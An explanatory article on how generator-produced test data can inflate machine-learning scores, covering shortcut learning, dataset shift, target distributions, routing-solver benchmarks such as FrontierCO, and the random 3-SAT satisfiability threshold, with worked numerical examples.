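# How the way test data is generated can inflate a model's measured performance, and how to choose test distributions that avoid it

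## What a test score estimates, and where the data comes in

A machine-learning model is a program fitted to examples rather than built from hand-written rules. Researchers test it by giving it problems with known answers and counting how many it gets right. This score measures performance on those problems, but people usually want to know how the model will do on others, such as the formulas an engineer will have to check next year. How well the score predicts that depends on where the test problems came from. In work on hard computational problems, the same program often generates both the training examples and the test problems. A model can then score highly by relying on regularities in that program's output, without being able to solve the problem in general.

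*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the norm of testing models on unseen data to DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the late 1980s. DARPA had spent years funding projects that made grand promises, and it could not tell whether anyone had made progress. It adopted a scheme with a fixed problem, public data for building models, and scoring on data the builders had not seen. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

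### Instances, labels and generators

An *instance* is one problem given to the model, and its *label* is the correct answer. Satisfiability, or SAT, is a convenient example. An instance of SAT is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c).

Each bracket is a *clause*, and the formula is true only if every clause contains at least one true part. Setting b and c to true makes the formula true whatever the value of a, so its label is "satisfiable". Adding a fourth clause, (not b or not c), changes the label to "unsatisfiable". The first two clauses together force b to be true, and the third then forces c to be true, but the fourth can't be true if b and c both are. In 3-SAT, a much-studied version of the problem, each clause has three parts.

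SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the instance. For SAT, the proof is a choice of values that satisfies the formula. The class coNP contains the problems in which every no answer has such a proof. Nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists believe that none exists and that NP and coNP therefore differ.

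Finding a label is believed to be harder than checking a proof of it. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT instance in polynomial time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is still unproven, conjectures that the worst case takes time exponential in the number of variables. Whether NP and coNP differ is also an open question.

Training sets can contain millions of labelled instances, and solving millions of hard problems one by one takes too much computation. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, describe the usual workaround. Researchers write a *generator*, a procedure that produces instances, and design it so that labelling them takes little computation. For example, the generator may transform a starting instance only in ways whose effect on the label is known. The researchers train the model on one batch of the output,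 the *training set*, and keep another batch as the *held-out test set*.

### The score as an average

*Accuracy* is the share of test instances on which the model's answer matches the label. For a model f and n test instances $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the measured accuracy is

$$\hat A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same average with errors in place of matches, and set beside it the expected error: the average over everything that the underlying distribution could yield, as if one had infinitely many instances. They give three conditions under which the measured average is a valid stand-in for the expected one. The test data must have played no part in building the model, the test instances must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of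 them.

A generator can meet these conditions better than almost any other source of data. Its runs can be independent, the researcher can discard any test instance that also appeared in training, and generating another hundred thousand instances takes almost no effort. But the conditions can all hold even when the test instances come from a different distribution than the one researchers care about.

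So two distributions need separate names. The *test distribution* consists of the instances, with their frequencies, from which the test set actually comes. The *target distribution* consists of the instances, with their frequencies, about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. Write $A_{\text{test}}(f)$ and $A_{\text{target}}(f)$ for the model's average accuracy over each. The *inflation* of the score is

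$$\text{inflation}(f) = A_{\text{test}}(f) - A_{\text{target}}(f),$$

and the error that a reader makes by taking the measured score at face value splits into two parts:

$$\hat A(f) - A_{\text{target}}(f) = \big[\hat A(f) - A_{\text{test}}(f)\big] + \big[A_{\text{test}}(f) - A_{\text{target}}(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is sampling error. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and standard statistics can give a margin of error for it. The second bracket is the inflation, which does not depend on n.

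Official guidance has recently become more careful about the first bracket. The February 2026 *New Report* from NIST, the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed list of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because the choice of questions was partly down to chance, and two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This distinction helps, but "similar" has to mean similar to the questions in the test. If a generator wrote those questions, the wider population is the rest of that generator's output, and measuring generalized accuracy does not reduce the inflation.

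The evaluator also usually can't work out the inflation by studying the generated data alone. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* about artificial records that stand in for private ones, such as hospital files. A finding on the artificial records holds for the real ones only if the generator preserved the property the finding depends on, and generally neither the people who made the records nor those who analyse them know which properties it preserved. These generators are at least statistical models fitted to real data, whereas the output of a program that writes logic puzzles from scratch is, if anything, less constrained to resemble a target distribution.

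### What a held-out set detects

Held-out data guards against memorisation. A model that stored every training instance with its label would score 100% on the training set and know nothing else. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses a definition that makes the idea exact: a model has memorised an example if it gets the example right only when the example was in the training set. The degree of memorisation is a difference between two probabilities,

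$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with the example}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it}).$$

Every held-out instance puts the model in the second situation, so whatever accuracy came from storing particular examples disappears from the score.

If a model picks up a quirk of the generator, relying on it raises the score on both the training set and the held-out set, because the same procedure made both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had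 learned to classify the objects by position and ignored their shape.

At least three rules fit the original pictures. A model could sort them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules do well on a test set made like the training set, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that no amount of testing on such data can tell them apart. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in generated data without solving the problem. People decide which rule is the intended one, and the training data don't record that decision.

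Outside toy cases, the size of the effect varies, but it can be large when the held-out score looks almost perfect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that flag malicious prompts, using prompts pooled from several existing datasets. It measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A simple classifier that read the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the datasets it had trained on. When the researchers left a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the AUC was 0.912. Each dataset here corresponds to a generator. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because an unfamiliar dataset may also contain kinds of attack that the classifier never had a chance to learn. Either way, the lower score is more relevant to predicting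 how the classifier will do on next month's prompts.

Withholding whole categories of task is a stricter test than a random split, but it can also fail. In one 2026 study, an automatic search rewrote a harness (the program that wraps a language model and manages its prompts and tools) to raise its score on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The researchers withheld several task types from the search, yet the rewritten harness came close to a perfect score on the test set. The study, *Harness-Delta Attribution*, concluded that the harness had absorbed benchmark-specific knowledge from the stronger model that proposed the rewrites, so the score was not the strong evidence of transfer it appeared to be.

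### An example with numbers

Yehuda and colleagues describe a trivial case of a misleading pattern, a dataset in which all the positive instances are shorter than the negative ones. Their own experiment, on database queries, found a less visible pattern with the same effect. The length difference is easy to produce by accident. Adding a clause made the satisfiable formula above unsatisfiable, and a generator that made all its negative instances that way would make them longer on average than its positive ones.

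In a hypothetical example with a looser link between length and label, a generator produces 1,000 instances, half of them positive. Among the positive instances, 90% are short, and among the negative ones, 80% are long. In the target distribution, half the instances are also positive, but length is unrelated to the label.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, positive | 450 | 50 |
| Generated, negative | 100 | 400 |
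| Target, positive | 250 | 250 |
| Target, negative | 250 | 250 |

Suppose a model uses only length and answers "positive" whenever the instance is short. On the generated data it gets 450 positive and 400 negative instances right, for an accuracy of 85%. On the target it gets 250 of each right, for an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. The generated data therefore inflates the model's accuracy by 35 percentage points. Increasing the test set from 1,000 to 100,000 instances reduces the standard error of the 85% from about 1.1 points to about 0.1, but it doesn't remove the inflation, because the score still estimates accuracy on the generated data rather than on the target.

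Real models are rarely this crude, and the damage from a partial shortcut is harder to notice. Suppose model A properly solves 20% of instances, spread evenly over both classes and both lengths, and uses length to answer the rest. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 88% on generated data and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% on the target. Model B properly solves 70% and guesses on the rest, so it scores 85% on both. A leaderboard built on generated data would rank A first. Inflation depends on the model as well as the two distributions, so subtracting the same number from every score cannot correct for it.

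### How the two distributions can differ

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified terms that different authors had used to mean different things. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs x changes, but the probability of each label y given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. In *prior probability shift*, the class shares P(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes, so the same input tends to get a different label.

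Changing only the proportion of positive instances can change a score. If the invented generator keeps the same lengths within each class but makes only 20% of instances positive, the length-reading model gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 82%, close to its old score. But a model that always answers "negative" would get 80%. Accuracy alone doesn't show how small that difference is, which is one reason evaluators also report precision and recall, which reflect false alarms and missed positives separately.

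When logic fixes the answer, each input x has one possible label, y = f(x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats this as a special case called deterministic labelling. For example, a formula is either satisfiable or not, whoever generated it. Concept shift in the full sense therefore cannot occur as long as the question stays the same and the labels are right. Labelling errors can reintroduce it, for instance if someone records "unsatisfiable" whenever a solver runs out of time.

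Under deterministic labelling, class shares can still change, but only because the mix of inputs changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separately lists the general case, in which inputs and class shares change together while P(y | x) stays the same, as mixed covariate shift. Evaluators should probably expect that mixture. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that covariate shift and prior probability shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics have found neither sufficient on its own for common tasks.

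Even without concept shift, where each formula keeps the same label, the relation between part of a formula and its label can change. This matters because a model may respond only to that part. In the invented example, 450 of the 550 short generated instances (82%) are positive, compared with 50% of the short instances in the target distribution. A model that reads only length would therefore be less accurate on the target if it learned to label short formulas positive.

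*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) turns this into a definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core part supplies during training, but carries none in deployment. This definition works for logic problems if "core" means whatever the model can actually extract from the formula by legitimate reasoning. If it meant the complete formula, the core part would already determine the label, and the formula's length could add no information even in the training data. For a hard problem, the model may be able to extract little by legitimate reasoning, so length could help a great deal.

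## Choosing the instances that the score should speak for

Measuring how much a score is inflated requires choosing a target distribution first. A score of 90% could be an accurate forecast for one company's delivery routes but badly inflated for routing in general. Test builders should therefore start by writing down the claim they want the score to support. It's easy to miss this step. Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2022) observe in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing* that researchers in many fields inherit well-known test suites from earlier work without necessarily checking whether the instances are varied or suitable.

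Different claims need different test distributions:

| Claim | Test distribution |
|---|---|
| The model will get about 90% of next year's cases right | Instances from actual use, in the proportions in which they occur |
| The model gets 90% of all instances of this size right | A uniform sample of a precisely defined space, or the whole space |
| The model has learned to carry out this kind of reasoning | Hard instances, which simple methods can't solve |
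| The model's answer is never more than 5% from the best one | The worst case |
| The model beats its rival on some kinds of instance but not on others | Several distributions, with a separate score for each |

### Instances from actual use

When a score is meant to measure how well a model will work in practice, the natural source of test instances is the application itself. A delivery company can save last year's orders for testing, and a chip designer can save last year's formulas. Real instances already have all the properties that matter, so nobody has to guess which ones to reproduce.

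There are often too few real instances. In a case study on university timetables, Smith-Miles and Muñoz had 8,199 instances, of which only 21 were real, all from the University of Udine. One of the two programs they compared did better on 8 of the 21, the other on 10, and the programs tied on 3. These results can't settle which program suits Udine, let alone other universities. Real instances also go out of date, and their owners may not want to publish them.

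A public library of instances can be much larger, but it usually isn't a random sample of use, because people tend to collect difficult instances. For example, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, assembled a benchmark from competitions and public repositories. For one problem, they left out some large real-world networks because a conventional solver could solve them within seconds. For another, they kept the instances on which a commercial solver was furthest from proving its answer optimal after an hour. This is a good way to find out where solvers still struggle, but it can't show how often they would struggle in practice, because it removes much of the easy work.

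### Uniform samples of a defined space

An evaluator without real instances can define a space exactly and sample it evenly or, better still, test all of it if it is small enough. Yehuda and colleagues tested a whole space for their database problem, which asks whether one query's results always contain another's. They ran their model on all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query had two conditions, and labelled the pairs with a conventional solver. This test has no sampling error and its coverage is clear, but it is feasible only because the queries are so short. It also shows a drawback of sampling evenly. More than 90% of the pairs had the same answer, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored above 90%.

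Uniform sampling can also leave out the structure that real problems have. In research on routing, the usual generator places each customer at a random point in a square, independently of the others. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that this is unlike real conditions and also gives a model few patterns to learn. A uniform sample supports claims only about the space it came from, which may not resemble anyone's workload.

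### Does a test need the hardest instances?

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) studied language models that reason from rules written in English. In one of their examples, Bob is round, round people are big, and big people are not green. Each step in working out that Bob isn't green follows mechanically from the one before, and a standard procedure finishes in time proportional to the length of the rules. A model could solve any number of these puzzles and still fail on rules that require trying out alternatives.

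They conclude that showing a model can learn an algorithmic skill requires showing that it can solve the hardest instances of the problem. They warn that ad-hoc sampling can "dramatically inflate model performance" by including too few difficult cases. For any reasoning test, they suggest asking whether the language of the task can express hard problems at all, and whether the sampling method produces them. Their own test draws formulas from the hard region of random satisfiability, near the ratio of clauses to variables at which formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

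Yehuda and colleagues are just as worried about easy generated data, but they grant that many applications only require solving an easier sub-problem. Their example is elastic image matching, finding the best way to deform one picture to fit another. The general problem is NP-complete, yet machine learning does very well at computer vision. They also note that researchers who benchmark conventional solvers look for especially slow instances, while people who train models generally prefer representative ones. Thyssens and colleagues go further, arguing that the main measure of a learned solver should be how well it fits the distribution it trained on, because no single solver can be expected to do well on every instance of an NP-hard problem.

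These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. If a company wants to know how often a model will be right on the company's formulas, the test should contain the same proportion of hard formulas as the company meets in practice. A test made only of hard ones would understate the model's usefulness. But if a researcher writes that a model "has learned to reason", a high average over mostly easy instances is weak evidence for that claim, and Richardson and Sabharwal are right to ask for more.

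The demand for the hardest instances also needs a limit. Conventional solvers also run out of time on them if they are large enough, and this isn't taken to mean that those solvers lack the skill. A fairer test would fix a size at which a conventional solver still finishes, then use the hard instances of that size. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In the Steiner tree problem, where the solver connects a set of points in a network using edges of the least total weight, the hard instances in *FrontierCO* have 64 to 4,096 nodes and the easy ones have 7,565 to 71,184. The instances that are slow for a conventional solver may also differ from those that a neural network gets wrong, so the evaluator should check this for the model being tested.

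A claim about the worst case is stronger still, and no random sample can establish it. If a model fails on one instance in a million, a test of 10,000 instances has about a 1% chance of containing a failure. Searching for failures works better than sampling at random. In MATILDA's *Travelling Salesman Problem* collection, part of an online library of test problems, some instances are random and others come from a search for ones that are especially hard or easy for two particular heuristics. The worst result from such a search shows that the true worst case is at least that bad, but only a proof can show that nothing worse exists.

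### Reporting several distributions separately

An evaluator who can't settle on one target can report a score for each of several. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this for predicting the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph such that no two are connected. It uses three standard random-graph generators, each with small and large graphs, and reports six separate scores for each model.

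The more accurate model depended on graph size, which an average over all sizes would have hidden. On small graphs from one generator, a graph neural network called GIN had an average error of 0.49, compared with 4.11 for a graph transformer. On large graphs from the same generator, GIN's error was 2.13 and the transformer's was 0.92. Someone who tested only one size would have chosen the wrong model for the other.

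Separate scores have drawbacks, though. Each set needs enough instances to give a precise result, and authors can emphasise whichever score makes their model look best. The sets may also share a weakness, as they do here, where all three came from artificial generators. But an evaluator who knows how common each kind of instance is in use can weight the separate scores to get a single estimate, which isn't possible if the only published number is an average.

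It also helps to change only one thing at a time between training and testing. In another part of *GraphBench*, on simulating classic graph algorithms, the test graphs are larger than the training graphs and come from a different distribution. If a model does worse on them, you can't tell from the score alone which change caused it.

### What happened when a routing solver left its generator

*FrontierCO* is one of the broadest tests of learned solvers on data unlike their training data. Feng and colleagues tested 16 solvers on eight optimisation problems. Some were neural networks that build solutions or guide a conventional solver, and others were language-model agents that write a solving program and improve it over many rounds. The training data came from synthetic generators, and the test instances came from competitions and public collections. Each problem had an easy set, which the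 best conventional solvers can now handle, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. Each solver had an hour per instance.

The results below are average gaps on the hard sets. The gap is how much worse a solution is than the best known one, and a solver that produces no valid solution gets a gap of 100%.

| Problem | Conventional solver | Best neural solver | Best language-model agent |
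|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum independent set | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Minimum dominating set | 0.63% | 100% | 5.71% |
| Travelling salesman | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Facility location | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| Capacitated p-median | 0.32% | 100% | 70.64% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Steiner tree | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

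The neural solvers came close to the conventional solver on scheduling and failed completely on two problems. One of the three agents narrowly beat the conventional solver on vehicle routing, and the other two narrowly beat it on the easy independent-set instances. The agents used o4-mini, a 2025 language model well behind those of late 2026, so the results in the last column are dated.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Feng and colleagues single out LEHD, a neural network that builds the tour one city at a time. Its reported gap was 0.72% on a standard synthetic benchmark, but in *FrontierCO* it was 10% on the easy set and 77% on the hard set. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the usual practice of training and testing on synthetic instances of the same size.

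Several other things changed between those numbers, starting with the definition of the gap. If c is the length of the solver's tour and c* is the length of the best known tour, routing researchers usually divide the difference by c*. Feng and colleagues use the primal gap, which for a completed tour divides by c:

$$g_{\text{routing}} = \frac{c-c^*}{c^*}, \qquad g_{\text{primal}} = \frac{c-c^*}{c}, \qquad g_{\text{routing}} = \frac{g_{\text{primal}}}{1-g_{\text{primal}}}.$$

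A tour twice as long as the best one has a routing gap of 100% and a primal gap of 50%, but the two measures nearly agree when gaps are small. LEHD's primal gap of 10.23% on the easy set corresponds to a routing gap of at least 11.4%, so the newer primal gap slightly understates the deterioration.

The treatment of failures matters much more, though only on the hard set. LEHD completed a tour for every easy instance but failed on some of the 19 hard ones, and each failure counted as a 100% gap. If the completed tours all had similar gaps, the published mean (76.84%) and standard deviation (34.23 points) imply that LEHD failed on about 13 hard instances and averaged a gap of about 27% on the other six. The failures would then account for roughly 68 of the mean's 77 points. This estimate is uncertain because the same standard deviation is also listed for another solver on the same set, so one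 of the two entries may be a misprint. LEHD's average solving time also fits the estimate only if that average excludes failed runs.

But the timings in the appendix make many failures likely. A single pass over 18,512 cities took LEHD 4,767 seconds, which is more than an hour, and the hard set goes up to 10 million cities. So the 77% mostly measures whether LEHD can finish in time. That's useful to know, but it doesn't mean that its tours are 77% worse. The *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) proposes a clearer arrangement, which reports results separately for instances with fewer than 1,000 cities, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000, and counts crashes, timeouts and very poor solutions separately, as reliability.

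The 77% is also weak evidence about performance on realistic instances, because the hard travelling-salesman instances are themselves synthetic. The easy set comes from TSPLIB, a long-established public library, so the rise from 0.72% to 10% is better evidence that a score on random points can mislead. But size and structure both changed in that comparison, since the easy instances have 1,002 to 18,512 cities that are not uniformly random points.

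The appendix gives some idea of how much size and layout each contribute. Feng and colleagues ran LEHD in a fast mode, with a single pass and no later improvement, on 11 of the easy instances. The gap averaged 13% on the six with fewer than 6,000 cities and 31% on the five with more than 11,000, so size clearly matters. The layout of the cities seems to matter too, because the gap on the 1,002-city instance was 17%, higher than on any of the other five with fewer than 6,000.

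Results on small structured instances suggest that size is the larger problem for LEHD. *RsGCN* (2025) reports a gap of 0.30% for LEHD on a 280-city TSPLIB instance after 100 rounds of improvement. In *FrontierCO*, LEHD's gap on vehicle-routing instances with 200 to 483 customers was only 1.97%. Structure alone can still hurt performance at modest sizes. RRNCO, a different neural solver, had a gap of 15.46% on real instances with at most 932 locations, where the distance from A to B could differ from the distance from B to A.

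None of this cleanly separates the effect of structure from the effect of size. Doing so would take four test sets: random points and structured instances, each at the training size and at a much larger size. With the same solver settings throughout, the evaluator could measure the effect of each change and whether both together hurt performance more than the sum of their separate effects.

LEHD's result also shouldn't be generalized to all learned solvers. SIL, another neural solver in the same comparison, had gaps of 2.51% on the easy set and 21.34% on the hard set. Hybrids that combine learned guidance with conventional search can do far better. On a TSPLIB instance with 13,509 cities, LEHD's single pass left a gap of 41.75%, while the hybrid in *Cascaded Large-Scale TSP Solving with Unified Neural Guidance* (2025) averaged 0.002% in an hour. However, a conventional genetic algorithm did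 about equally well, so the search may explain most of the improvement.

### When training and test instances share a base

Thyssens and colleagues instead tied their routing test data more closely to the training data. They generated a fixed base of 200, 500 or 10,000 locations, then made each training or test instance by randomly selecting 100 of them. Each test instance was a new combination, but its individual locations could have appeared many times in training. They wanted to reflect the situation of a delivery company that repeatedly serves the same customers, in different combinations each day.

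They conclude that this narrows the gap between learned and conventional solvers, but their detailed results are more mixed. For three learned methods, they compared training on the fixed base with training on fresh instances from the wider distribution, always testing on selections from the base. Training on the base worked better in 13 of 24 comparisons. On one set of vehicle-routing problems, training on the base reduced one method's gap from 9.5% to 1.8% but increased another's from 2.9% to 10.0%. The learned methods clearly beat the conventional solver on only one set, also in vehicle routing, where the best one found routes 4.2% cheaper. The conventional solver stayed ahead on nearly all the others.

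The design is still useful because it shows how the same score can be fair or inflated. A company whose customers rarely change is right to test on familiar locations, since new ones would understate how well the model will do. But the same test could inflate the score for a company that wants to buy the trained model and use it in another city. That company needs a test set from a base that the model has never seen.

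### Seeing which kinds of instance are missing

Even with a clear target, it's hard to tell by reading a few thousand instances whether a test set covers it. Instance space analysis, which Smith-Miles and co-workers developed, turns the collection into a map. The evaluator first measures a set of features for every instance, such as its size or how tightly constrained it is, and runs several algorithms on all of them. Software then selects the features that best track the algorithms' performance and combines them into two coordinates,

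$$z = A f,$$

where f is the list of selected features and A is a matrix with two rows. Each instance becomes a point on the plane. In the timetabling study, the software reduced 32 features to 7 before calculating the coordinates.

The limits of each feature give the map a boundary beyond which no instance can lie. Empty areas inside the boundary represent kinds of instance that the test set lacks. The evaluator can generate instances aimed at these gaps, add them to the test set, and redraw the map. The software also marks each algorithm's *footprint*, the region where the evidence suggests that it performs well.

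Smith-Miles and Muñoz report that randomly generated instances typically bunch near the centre, with average values for most features. The timetabling results suggest that such instances often fail to separate two programs, and can favour the one that does slightly worse on realistic problems. The two programs tied on 68% of the 4,492 random instances, and where they differed, the second won about twice as often as the first. On 3,686 instances generated to resemble real timetables, they tied on only 17%, and the first was slightly ahead.

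*Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) found similar gaps when it mapped benchmark programs for tools that write software tests automatically. The commonly used benchmarks covered only a small part of the map, and every tool did well on programs with little nesting and few complicated methods. Researchers have since applied the approach to areas including autonomous driving and sports timetabling, and *instancespace* (2025) provides it as a Python package.

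The map has two weaknesses for judging learned models. It shows which kinds of instance exist in the test set but not how common they are in use, so filling every gap evenly gives a varied test rather than a representative one. It also depends on the features and algorithms that the evaluator supplies. A neural network may rely on something that makes no difference to conventional algorithms, such as the order in which a formula lists its clauses, and the software would then be unlikely to select that feature. Including the model among the algorithms and any suspected shortcuts among the features helps with this. Even a few real instances are worth plotting, because they show whether the test set has anything near them.

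### Writing the target down

A written specification makes the evaluator settle these choices before seeing any scores. It is precise enough if two people working from it separately would collect comparable test sets. The specification below is for a hypothetical chip company that wants a model to predict whether a formula is satisfiable before the company spends time on a full solver run. The numbers are illustrative.

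| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's accuracy on the formulas that the company's checking tool will produce over the next 12 months |
| Instance | One formula, exactly as the tool sends it to the solver |
| Population | Formulas from all current chip projects, each project counting in proportion to the number it produces |
| Size | 1,000 to 200,000 variables, with a separate count of formulas outside this range |
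| Test sample | 4,000 formulas chosen at random from the latest three months of logs, with training data only from earlier months and no duplicates of training formulas |
| Class shares | As they occur in the logs, without rebalancing |
| Labels | The answer of a conventional solver with a 24-hour limit, with a separate count of formulas that it can't settle |
| Model failures | Count as wrong answers, with their number also reported separately |
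| Additional scores | One for each project and size range, and one for 500 hard random formulas, which stay out of the main score |
| Outside the claim | Other companies' formulas, new families of chip, and satisfiability in general |

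## Drawing instances at random

The chip company's specification sets aside 500 hard random formulas for a separate score. A short program can produce random formulas, but the obvious programs mostly produce easy ones, often because the answer can be guessed from the formula's length.

A random 3-SAT generator builds each clause by picking three different variables and negating each with probability one half. The person running it chooses n, the number of variables, and r, the ratio of clauses to variables, which largely determines how hard the test is.

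### Early results on random formulas

In the 1980s, researchers began to ask how long solvers take on average rather than in the worst case. The average depends on how instances are distributed. One distribution they studied was the constant-probability model, in which every variable and every negated variable joins each clause with the same fixed probability. Theorists proved in papers such as Brown and Purdom's *Polynomial-average-time satisfiability problems* (1987) that some random formulas take only polynomial time on average. This seemed odd because nobody could solve satisfiability efficiently in general.

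Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, explain that the good average times were partly due to the generator, which produces clauses of varying length. If the fixed probability is low, some clauses are empty or have only one part. An empty clause can never be true, and single-part clauses force values that soon contradict each other, so a solver can quickly show that the formula is unsatisfiable. If the probability is high enough to avoid such clauses, the clauses are long and almost any choice of values satisfies them.

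Giving every clause exactly three parts removes this problem, but the formulas can still be easy. The paper *Random k-SAT* describes a result by Chao and Franco about a very simple procedure. If some clause has only one undecided part left, the procedure makes that part true. Otherwise, it gives a random variable a random value. It never revises a choice. When r is below 8/3 (about 2.67), the probability that it finds a satisfying assignment stays above some fixed positive level, however large the formula is.

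In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) ran large-scale experiments to find out when random formulas become hard. They agreed with earlier observers that random formulas often seem surprisingly easy to test, but showed that the right distribution and parameter values produce hard ones. Their work led researchers to adopt fixed-length clauses as the standard and to choose r carefully.

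### A rule that only counts clauses

It's possible to see why r matters so much by counting satisfying assignments. A clause with three different variables is false for exactly one of the eight ways of setting them. Any given assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and satisfies all rn clauses with probability (7/8)^(rn). There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number that satisfy the formula is

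$$E = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{rn}.$$

*Random k-SAT* credits this kind of argument to Franco and Paull, whose work began the mathematical study of random k-SAT, the version with k parts in each clause. For n = 100, the expected numbers are:

| Clauses per variable (r) | Clauses | Expected satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2^81 |
| 3 | 300 | 2^42 |
| 4.27 | 427 | 2^18 |
| 5 | 500 | 2^4 |
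| 6 | 600 | 2^−16 |
| 8 | 800 | 2^−54 |

The probability that a formula has a satisfying assignment can't exceed the expected number of satisfying assignments, so at r = 8 fewer than one formula in 10^16 is satisfiable. A large expected number doesn't prove that most formulas are satisfiable, because a few formulas with a huge number of solutions could produce it. At r = 5, for example, the average is about 13 satisfying assignments, but most formulas have none. At r = 3, nearly every formula of this size is satisfiable.

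Suppose a test builder draws r, the number of clauses per variable, evenly between 1 and 8 to get a varied test. Formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable near r = 4.27, so about 47% of them are satisfiable. A rule that answers "satisfiable" whenever r is below 4.27 is nearly always right, even though the classes look well balanced and the formulas can all be different.

For a rough estimate of the rule's accuracy, suppose that the share of satisfiable formulas falls linearly from 100% to 0% as r rises by one unit, with the midpoint at 4.27. One seventh of the formulas lie in that range, and the rule gets a quarter of those wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/28, or about 96%. If every formula had r = 4.27, the rule would do no better than chance, so varying r inflates its score by about 46 percentage points.

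Larger formulas make the inflation worse, because the switch becomes more abrupt as n grows. If the switch took only half a unit, the rule would be 98% accurate. Doubling the number of variables to make the test harder would therefore make the rule more reliable.

### The satisfiability threshold

*Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (Larrabee and Tsuji, 1992) compared formulas of different sizes. At every ratio of clauses to variables below 4.2, the share of satisfiable formulas rose as the number of variables increased, and at every ratio above 4.2 it fell. Later estimates put the threshold at about 4.267. When the number of variables is very large, almost every formula below this ratio is satisfiable and almost every formula above it is not.

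Close to the threshold, about half the formulas are satisfiable and all have nearly the same number of clauses, so a model can't predict the label by counting clauses. Conventional solvers also tend to take longest there, and Gomes and Walsh (2006) explain why in *Randomness and Structure*. A solver chooses a value for one variable and then tries to solve the smaller formula that remains. With few clauses, most choices lead to a solution, and with many clauses, a wrong choice soon produces a contradiction. Near the threshold, the smaller formula tends to look much like the original, and the solver has to make many more choices before it can determine whether an earlier one was right.

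Drawing formulas at the threshold stops a model from scoring well by counting clauses, but it doesn't always make the test one of hard reasoning. In 2-SAT, where each clause has two parts, the switch occurs at one clause per variable, but a solver can settle any 2-SAT formula in polynomial time. Formulas that mix two-part and three-part clauses also seem to take only polynomial time when fewer than 40% of the clauses have three parts.

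The value 4.267 also applies only to very large formulas. On small ones the switch is gradual, and its midpoint can lie elsewhere. Using 4.267 for every size could therefore produce small formulas that are mostly satisfiable and large ones that are evenly split, so a model could partly predict the label from the number of variables. Finding the ratio that gives an even split separately for each size avoids this. Richardson and Sabharwal did roughly this, drawing most of their formulas from the range of r where the probability of being satisfiable was between 0.4 and 0.6.

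Sampling at the threshold removes the crudest shortcut, but others may remain, and the evaluator still has to look for them. For example, if two formulas have the same number of clauses but most variables in one appear mainly unnegated, that formula is more likely to be satisfiable, because setting those variables to true satisfies many clauses at once.

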